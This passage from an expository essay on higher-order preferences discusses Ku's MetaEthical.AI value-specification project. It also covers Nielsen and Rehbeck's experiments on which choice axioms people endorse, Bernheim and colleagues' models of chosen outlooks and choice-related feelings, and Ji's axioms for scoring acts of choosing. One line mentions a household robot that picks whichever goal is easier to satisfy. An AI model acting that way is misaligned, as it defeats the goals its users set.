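(The other three orders do no better than third in either column.) The town should build the park if the list has one park, and the library if it has two. Ku replied that the first version takes a way of dividing up the world as given, perhaps from an oracle or from the model that the AI has inferred. An oracle may not help here, because there really are two possible parks. Merging any outcomes that everyone is indifferent between would put the park first again, but a single resident with a mild liking for green benches would then split them and put the library first.

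### A better explanation for whom

The program picks the algorithm that best explains the brain, and a commenter on the 2021 talk asked whose standard decides which explanation is best. A being with perfect knowledge of physics and of every particle in a woman's head could predict which button she will press, and the state of each of her cells, without mentioning a want or a belief. Its best explanation of her would contain no preferences of any order. The commenter would want to tell such a being to model people by their own standards for what has beliefs and desires.

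The same commenter gave the example of a thermostat, in which a strip of metal bends with the heat and works a switch. We can't say what temperature the thermostat is "for" until we know whether the switch controls a heater or an air conditioner. If desires are like that, we can't determine them from the brain alone, even with a complete model of it.

Ku dealt with the thermostat example by saying that a thought's internal role is enough to settle what it is about, given how the world is. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" may pick out the same animals and still differ in meaning, and the difference shows up in how a person reasons. Ku gave a functionalist answer to the question of whose standard counts. On this view, physical states really are beliefs or desires if they play the right role, even if someone else can predict the body without mentioning that role. To help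 specify these roles, Ku used the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which explains a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

The reply shows that a being with perfect knowledge of physics could still recognise desires if someone gave it the four criteria, but not why it should use those four. Compression has some claim to be neutral, since a shorter description is shorter for anyone (up to the choice of language). Rationality and ambition don't, because they express what we look for when we want to understand each other. This objection isn't fatal, and relying on such criteria is close to what Armstrong and Mindermann said all human observers do. But if two people weighed the criteria differently, they could find different higher-order preferences in the same brain, and no further fact in the causal model would determine which of them was right.

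### The project after 2021

Ku's last post about MetaEthical.AI is the recording of the talk, from April 2021, in which Stuart Armstrong asked questions. By mid-2026 Ku had not posted a new version of the specification, so there was no published fix for the missing lotteries. In an undated comment, Ku said that about 42% of the program's procedures had automated tests, mostly the easier ones, because code for an infinitely powerful computer is hard to test on an ordinary one. Ku expected any remaining bugs to be fairly minor and invited readers to replace parts of the theory with their own.

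Ku later joined a team that looks for concepts inside AI models. The team starts with a list of related concepts and writes down the relations between them. Hänni, who described the framework for the team, called the write-up an interim report and said nobody had run the experiments yet. Both projects try to identify a state by its relations to other states, and researchers can at least examine the inside of a model on a computer.

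People who work on exact mathematical goals for AI still mention the specification. *formal alignment*, a post that surveys such proposals, argues for goals that would lead to good outcomes no matter which system pursued them. A commenter objected that MetaEthical.AI fails this condition because it describes how an agent works. But the agent it describes is the human being, and any AI could in theory pursue the resulting goal.

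## Experiments and axioms on preferred preferences, 2021 to 2026

Ku's program would find a person's standards for making decisions in a complete model of her brain. An easier method is to ask her which standards she wants to meet and let her answer affect what she earns. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) did this in *When Choices Are Mistakes* with choice axioms such as transitivity. They wanted to know whether people who violate an axiom disagree with it or have made a mistake. They count a violation as a mistake if the person wouldn't stand by it once she understood both the axiom and her own choices.

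### Asking people which axioms they want

The main results come from 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. Each first considered 18 rules, shown as patterns of coloured circles. The circles stood for lotteries with prizes from $0 to $30, but participants didn't know which lotteries. For each rule, they decided whether to let the experimenters apply it on their behalf or to choose for themselves. Suppose a participant accepts transitivity, then picks lottery A over B and B over C. If this rule determines her pay, she gets A rather than C, whereas if she had turned the rule down, she would choose between A and C herself.

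Six of the rules were axioms and six were their opposites. The opposite of transitivity, for example, is that someone who picks A over B and B over C should pick C over A. The remaining six rules were meaningless, and made it harder to notice that the other twelve came in pairs.

Participants then made 33 choices among lotteries that Nielsen and Rehbeck had selected because people tend to violate the axioms when choosing among them. They then saw every conflict between their choices and the rules they had accepted. In one example, a participant chooses a 20% chance of $10 over either a 20% chance of $7 or a 40% chance of $6. When the $7 option is removed, she chooses the 40% chance of $6, although she has accepted a rule that removing an option she didn't choose should not change her choice. She can then drop the rule, change either choice, do both, or leave everything as it was.

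The table gives the share of participants who accepted each axiom, the share who accepted its opposite, and what participants did about violations of the axioms they had accepted. The last three columns leave out a few cases in which participants changed both sides or were still inconsistent after a change.

| Axiom | Accepted it | Accepted its opposite | Changed their choices | Dropped the axiom | Left the conflict |
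|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance: take the lottery with better chances of a high prize | 90% | 9% | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| Consistency: make the same choice every time | 85% | 5% | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Transitivity | 83% | 11% | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Irrelevant alternatives: ignore options you wouldn't pick | 83% | 12% | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Independence | 83% | 14% | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Branch independence: ignore a part that both lotteries share | 82% | 15% | 55% | 0% | 41% |
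| All six | about 85% | 11% | 47% | 13% | 37% |

Participants were no better at obeying the axioms they had accepted than those they had turned down. They violated the accepted axioms 30% of the time and the others 24% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But when they resolved a conflict by changing either their choices or their acceptance of the axiom, and not both, they changed their choices about four times out of five.

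Whether a preference for a rule prevailed seems to have depended on how sensible the rule looked next to the choices, not on the preference's order. In the old dispute about authority, this is closer to Watson's view than to Frankfurt's. Preferences for the opposite rules are of the same higher order, since they are also about how to choose, but they usually lost. When participants had accepted one of those rules and then violated it, they dropped the rule in 35% of cases and changed their choices in only 20%.

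Some participants may have left conflicts unresolved because they were tired. They did so slightly more often at the last opportunity than at the first, and in another version of the experiment, which charged participants $1 for choosing by themselves, the share of conflicts left unresolved rose from 33% to 65%. A person can also like both a rule and an exception to it. Nielsen and Rehbeck cite an argument by Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler that such a person may side with the rule on one occasion and with her choice on another, without abandoning either in general.

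Participants left half of their violations of dominance in place, although dominance was the most popular axiom. People who want money have no obvious reason to accept worse chances of getting it, so many of these participants probably hadn't understood the explanation. Participants were least likely to resolve conflicts with dominance, independence and branch independence, which all involve mixing lotteries. Nielsen and Rehbeck can't tell whether that reflects confusion or a real attitude to mixtures.

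### Deference to the experimenter

Students may assume that a rule on a professor's screen is a good one. Nielsen and Rehbeck included the opposite rules to detect this, presenting them in the same format and with the same payments. Participants who accepted whatever they were shown, or who only wanted to avoid making decisions, would have accepted the opposites too, but few did. According to the online appendix, 39% of participants accepted all six axioms and none of the opposites, and only one person accepted all twelve rules.

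This rules out blind deference, but a participant may still guess that an economist approves of transitivity and disapproves of its opposite, and answer accordingly. Nielsen and Rehbeck deliberately made the opposites unappealing, and they concede that this makes the level of the acceptance rates for the axioms hard to interpret. Their best protection against deference is that participants faced conflicts only with rules they had accepted themselves, and could resolve them in either direction.

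The follow-up experiment gives more reason for doubt. Nielsen and Rehbeck recruited 500 people online and tested only independence and its opposite. Three-quarters accepted independence and a quarter accepted the opposite, so people could still tell them apart. But they handled the conflicts in almost the same way:

| Rule they had accepted and violated | Changed their choices | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
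|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Its opposite | 31% | 22% | 41% |

If changing one's choices to fit independence shows that the original choices were mistakes, changing them to fit the opposite rule should show the same, a conclusion hardly anyone would accept. Inattention probably explains why some people accepted the opposite rule, since those who did worse on questions about the instructions were more likely to accept it. Even so, changing choices to fit independence is weak support for the axiom, which von Neumann and Morgenstern needed for utilities with meaningful intervals.

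The online participants also took a test of cognitive reflection, whose questions tempt people to give a quick wrong answer. Those who scored below average more often changed their choices to fit the independence axiom (36%) than dropped the axiom (17%), while those who scored above average did each about equally often (27% and 30%). Perhaps the more reflective participants were more willing to reject a rule they had accepted too hastily.

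In their 2019 working paper, Nielsen and Rehbeck interpreted the results to mean that most violations in their sample were mistakes. In the published article, they claim only that violations can be mistakes. The later wording is better, because participants corrected just under half of the violations (47%) in favour of the axiom.

### What accepting an axiom reveals

The experiment measures only a small part of a preference about decision criteria. For each rule, a participant compares having the rule applied with choosing for herself. These comparisons don't show whether she ranks transitivity above independence, although an extra part of the experiment asked participants to rank the axioms. No one chose between lotteries over axioms, so the answers don't determine a utility function with meaningful intervals over criteria.

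Her motive is also unclear. She may accept transitivity because she values consistency, because she expects it to get her better lotteries than she would pick when tired, or because it saves her a decision. Only the first is a preference for the rule itself. In the other two cases she wants the rule for its effects, as the car salesman wanted to like knick-knacks. Someone who agrees with transitivity and expects to obey it anyway has no strong reason to accept the offer. The $1 charge was meant for such people, and it made participants accept the rules slightly more often.

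### Choosing an outlook

Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants had to decide which rules to follow, whereas *A Theory of Chosen Preferences* (Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues, 2021) models a person who decides which preferences to have. She adopts a worldview, which shapes how she judges her experiences from then on. When she considers a new worldview, she judges the future it would lead to partly by her current worldview and partly by the new one. The weight she gives each depends on a trait that Bernheim and colleagues call mindset flexibility.

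Suppose an idealistic woman can work in a school or a bank. By her present outlook, the school is worth 6 and the bank 0. If she became money-minded, the bank would be worth 10 to her and the school 2. A proof in the online appendix uses this formula for the value of adopting a new outlook:

(1 − λ) × U(new outlook, action) + λ × U(current outlook, action)

The action is the one she would take with the new outlook, and λ is the weight on her current outlook. If she stays idealistic, she works in the school, which is worth 6 in both terms. If she becomes money-minded, she works in the bank, which is worth 10 by her new outlook and 0 by her current one.

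| Weight on current outlook | Staying idealistic | Becoming money-minded |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 6 | 8 |
| 0.4 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.7 | 6 | 3 |
| 1 | 6 | 0 |

She changes her outlook if the weight on her current one is below 0.4. Once she is money-minded she will never change back, because the bank is then worth 10 by her current outlook and the school is worth at most 6 by either. Coming to care half about money and half about ideals would be worse for her than a full change, because the bank would be worth 5 instead of 10 by her new outlook and still 0 by her present one. Bernheim and colleagues prove that with two actions and a range of outlooks between two extremes, the best new outlook is always one of the extremes.

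In the top row, all the weight is on her current outlook, which makes her the agent described earlier who must prefer her own preferences. In the bottom row, all the weight is on the new outlook, and she resembles the household robot that picked whichever goal was easier to satisfy.

The formula selects an outlook by scoring the alternatives. In that sense it is a higher-order utility function. It also takes ordinary utilities as input, so it fits the phrase "a utility function about utility" better than most of the functions economists have given similar names. But it doesn't account for a person's views about which outlook is good to have. The idealist may be appalled at the idea of becoming money-minded, even if she would go on teaching. The formula would count her dislike of the bank but not her dislike of the outlook. The trait that sets the weights is also a fact about her that she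 has not chosen or endorsed.

The 10 and the 6 come from different rankings, so they again lack a common unit. Doubling both money-minded numbers makes the woman change her outlook whenever the weight on her current one is below 0.7. A common scale has to come from how she chooses between outlooks, or from a measure of satisfaction that applies to both.

### When choosing affects how people feel

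Economists usually infer what is good for someone from what she chooses. This fails if choosing itself makes her proud, guilty or anxious, as Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024) point out. For example, suppose a man passes a charity collector on his way into a supermarket:

| Situation | His welfare |
|---|---|
| No collector is there | 10 |
| A collector is there and he gives $5 | 8 |
| He uses the side door to avoid the collector | 6 |

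He is happiest if nobody asks him for money. But avoiding the collector makes him feel guilty, so he uses the main door and gives $5. Someone who watches him choose between the doors will conclude that he likes being asked. A man who enjoys giving, and would be worse off without the collector, would also use the main door.

The first man could be offered an earlier choice, such as whether to shop on a day with no collector, but he may then feel guilty about that choice instead. Ji reports that Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky showed that adding more stages, however many, does not solve the problem. Noor had found the same with temptation.

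Their solution combines choices with reports of feelings. Participants choose from menus they didn't select, so they aren't responsible for what is on offer. They also report how much pride, guilt or other feelings they associate with each option on each menu. The analyst then infers from their choices how much those feelings matter. If people regularly give up $3 to avoid a certain level of guilt, the analyst can value that guilt at $3. This method measures welfare for every combination of an option and the menu it came from, including combinations that nobody could choose between without changing how they felt.

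This method depends on which feelings are on the list. Suppose the man by the supermarket also resents being put on the spot, equally whether he gives or refuses. The analyst then can't tell from his choices at the door how much the resentment matters. The analyst has to learn its importance from menus whose options differ in resentment, and assume that it matters equally everywhere.

Ji adds that even a complete record of someone's choices and feelings may not settle what to do for him. Suppose a mother knows that if she asks her son to tidy his room, he will play with his phone instead and feel guilty. If she cares about how he feels now, she should tidy the room herself without asking him. If she thinks the guilt will help him grow up, she should ask. If his father sees her ask but doesn't know whether she cares about the boy's feelings now or his growing up, he can't tell from her decision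 whether the boy feels guilty.

### Ji's score for acts of choosing

Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky estimate the value of choosing from data on feelings. Ji starts from axioms instead, and imagines someone who cares only about acts of choosing and not about what they lead to. He writes each act as (x, A), for the chosen option and its menu, and proves that if her ranking of acts obeys his axioms, a formula of this form represents it:

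V(x, A) = v(x) − v(r(A))

Here v is an ordinary utility function for the preference she thinks the chooser should ideally have. The chooser may be herself or another person. The second term, r(A), is a reference option from the same menu, and she judges the choice by how far it is above or below that reference.

Suppose she values a fair division of money at 6 and a selfish one at 2. The score for choosing each depends on the reference:

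| Act | Reference is the worst option | Reference is halfway | Reference is the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing fair over selfish | +4 | +2 | 0 |
| Having only one option | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Choosing selfish over fair | 0 | −2 | −4 |

In the first column, good choices earn credit but bad ones carry no penalty. Ji calls this attitude pure libertarianism, and its +4 is the gap in value that Halldén used. In the last column, the best anyone can do is avoid blame. Ji calls this pure paternalism, because a parent with this attitude can always guarantee the top score by leaving her child no choice. One can read a positive score as pride and a negative one as guilt or disappointment.

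Unlike ordinary utilities, the scores have a natural zero, which is the value of having no choice. Each score is a difference, so adding 10 to the values of both divisions leaves the whole table unchanged.

That comes from the main axiom, which Ji calls Relativity. It requires any two menus to each have an option, possibly a lottery, such that choosing one is as good as choosing the other. Otherwise, every choice from one menu, however bad, would be better than every choice from the other, and the person judging would be ranking the menus by what was on them. When each menu has only one option, the axiom implies that the two choices are equally good, so taking $100 when nothing else is on offer is no better an act of choosing than taking $1 when nothing else is on offer.

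The choice of reference can change who deserves praise. In one of Ji's examples, a parent values homework at 10, playing outside at 2 and television at 0. Bob can do homework or watch television, and does homework 55% of the time, for an average value of 5.5. Cindy can play outside or watch television, and always plays outside. Measured against the worst option on each menu, Bob scores 5.5 and Cindy 2. Measured against the best, Bob scores −4.5 and Cindy 0. With a reference halfway between the two, Bob scores 0.5 and Cindy 1, so the parent rewards Cindy. But if the television had been broken and Cindy could only play outside, she would score 0 and Bob would get the reward, even though both children behaved the same as before.

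Ji also uses these values to score whole rankings. He supposes that the child will face each pair of options with equal probability, and adds up the values of the child's choices. A child who ranks homework first, playing outside second and television last would choose options worth 10, 10 and 2, for a score of 22. One who swaps the last two scores 20, and one with the reverse ranking scores 2. This is a utility function over preferences in the strict sense, with a stated domain. Oddly, a child who is indifferent among all three also scores 22, because Ji assumes that ties go to the option the parent favours. Many parents would not consider that child as good as one who wants to do his homework.

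### Giving up the best outcome

Nobody is proud of choosing clean water over polluted water. In Ji's main model, the reference therefore depends on what the chooser is expected to do as well as on the ideal. If u measures how attractive each option is expected to be to the chooser, the value of the reference is:

v(r(A)) = max [v(x) + u(x)] − max u(y)

This is Gul and Pesendorfer's formula for temptation, used for a new purpose. Suppose a man, whom Ji calls the dictator, divides money between himself and someone else. The ideal counts what the other person gets, and the expected attraction is what he gets himself. He can choose $5 each, or $6 for himself and $4 for the other person. The reference is the largest combined amount, 10, minus the most he could keep, 6, which is 4. Choosing the equal split therefore scores 5 − 4, or 1. If a third option of $6.50 each is added, the reference rises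 to 13 − 6.50, or 6.50, and choosing the new option scores 0. The new option is better for both people, but he gives up nothing by choosing it, so he can't be proud of it.

Ji suggests a test based on this. Suppose the man also cares about money, and a point of pride is worth $2 to him. The menu without the $6.50 option gives him $5 plus $2 of pride, a total of $7, while the larger menu gives him only $6.50. He should therefore secretly remove the $6.50 option, even though it would have made both of them richer. If that option paid each of them more than $7, he should keep it. In earlier models of temptation, guilt and pride, no one would remove such an option, so seeing people do it would be strong evidence for a preference about choosing.

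But removing the option is also a choice. The man may keep the option to avoid feeling bad about costing the other person $1.50, even though he would have been proud of the equal split. This is the same problem as with the supermarket door, and Ji accepts that it weakens the test. He suggests applying Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky's method to the same game to see whether a dictator is better off when someone else removes the option.

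### What choices from a menu can't show

The formula explains Ji's claim that, with a fixed menu, a second-order preference of this kind can't be distinguished from a first-order one. In the table of fair and selfish choices, the fair choice scores 4 more than the selfish one in every column. The reference shifts both scores equally, so it doesn't affect which is higher. If the woman chooses fairly, she may be proud of choosing fairly or may just like fair divisions, and an observer can't tell which from her choices on that menu.

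An observer can't learn anything about the reference just by showing her many different menus. On each menu, the same reference applies to every option, so she picks whatever has the highest v, as a person with one ordinary preference would. She still chooses like such a person if she also cares about outcomes, because Ji's extended model only adds another utility for each option. The observer has to find out how she compares a choice from one menu with a choice from another. People rarely face such comparisons. Diners, for example, don't choose between having the salad when a burger is on the menu and having it when no burger is.

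### Choosing a dictator by past choices

Ji's most direct test creates such comparisons. A recipient picks one of several candidates to be the dictator who will divide money between the two of them. He knows which divisions will be available, and he sees what each candidate chose in an earlier game and what the alternatives were. The candidates had no control over their menus and didn't know that anyone would use their choices this way. The recipient cares only about his own money, which the earlier games didn't affect, so he should consider what the choices reveal rather than what they produced.

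Suppose the recipient's dictator will have two options, $5 each or $6 for the dictator and $4 for the recipient. There are five candidates:

| Candidate's earlier choice | Ji's predicted rank | Recipient's expected money |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split over selfish split | First | $5 |
| A larger equal split over both | Tied second | $4.50 |
| Equal split, with no alternative | Tied second | $4.50 |
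| Selfish split, with no alternative | Tied second | $4.50 |
| Selfish split over equal split | Last | $4 |

The predicted ranking doesn't follow from Ji's numbers for the dictator. Under those numbers, the reference for the two-option menu is worth 4, the same as the selfish split, so the last candidate would tie with the three in the middle. The ranking does follow if the expected attraction of money counts half as much, which raises the reference to 4.50.

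The right-hand column assumes that the recipient thinks half of all people prefer the equal split and that candidates don't change their minds. The first candidate will then give him $5 and the last will give him $4. The other three haven't revealed which split they prefer, so he expects $4.50 from each. An ordinary preference for money, together with ordinary beliefs about people, produces the same ranking as Ji's axioms.

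Ji intends the game to turn a preference for wealth into a preference over the dictators' preferences, so that an experimenter could check each axiom separately. For example, one axiom implies that only a candidate dictator's top choice from the menu matters. Suppose two candidates both took the larger equal split when it was available, but one was fair and the other selfish when it wasn't. If the larger split will be available in the recipient's game, the axiom implies that the recipient should have no preference between them. An experimenter could test whether people ignore the difference or still favour the fair candidate.

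The test would show whether the axioms describe how people rank others by their choices, but not whether anyone values a preference for its own sake, because the recipient wants a fair dictator only for the money. A variation might come closer by giving the dictator in the new game just one option, so that his preferences can't affect the payment. A recipient who cares only about money should then pay nothing to pick a candidate. If he pays 50 cents to pick the fair candidate, he seems to care about the candidate's preferences themselves, unless he is rewarding the candidate's past behaviour.

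The April 2025 version of Ji's paper presents the dictator game as a proposal and reports no data from it.
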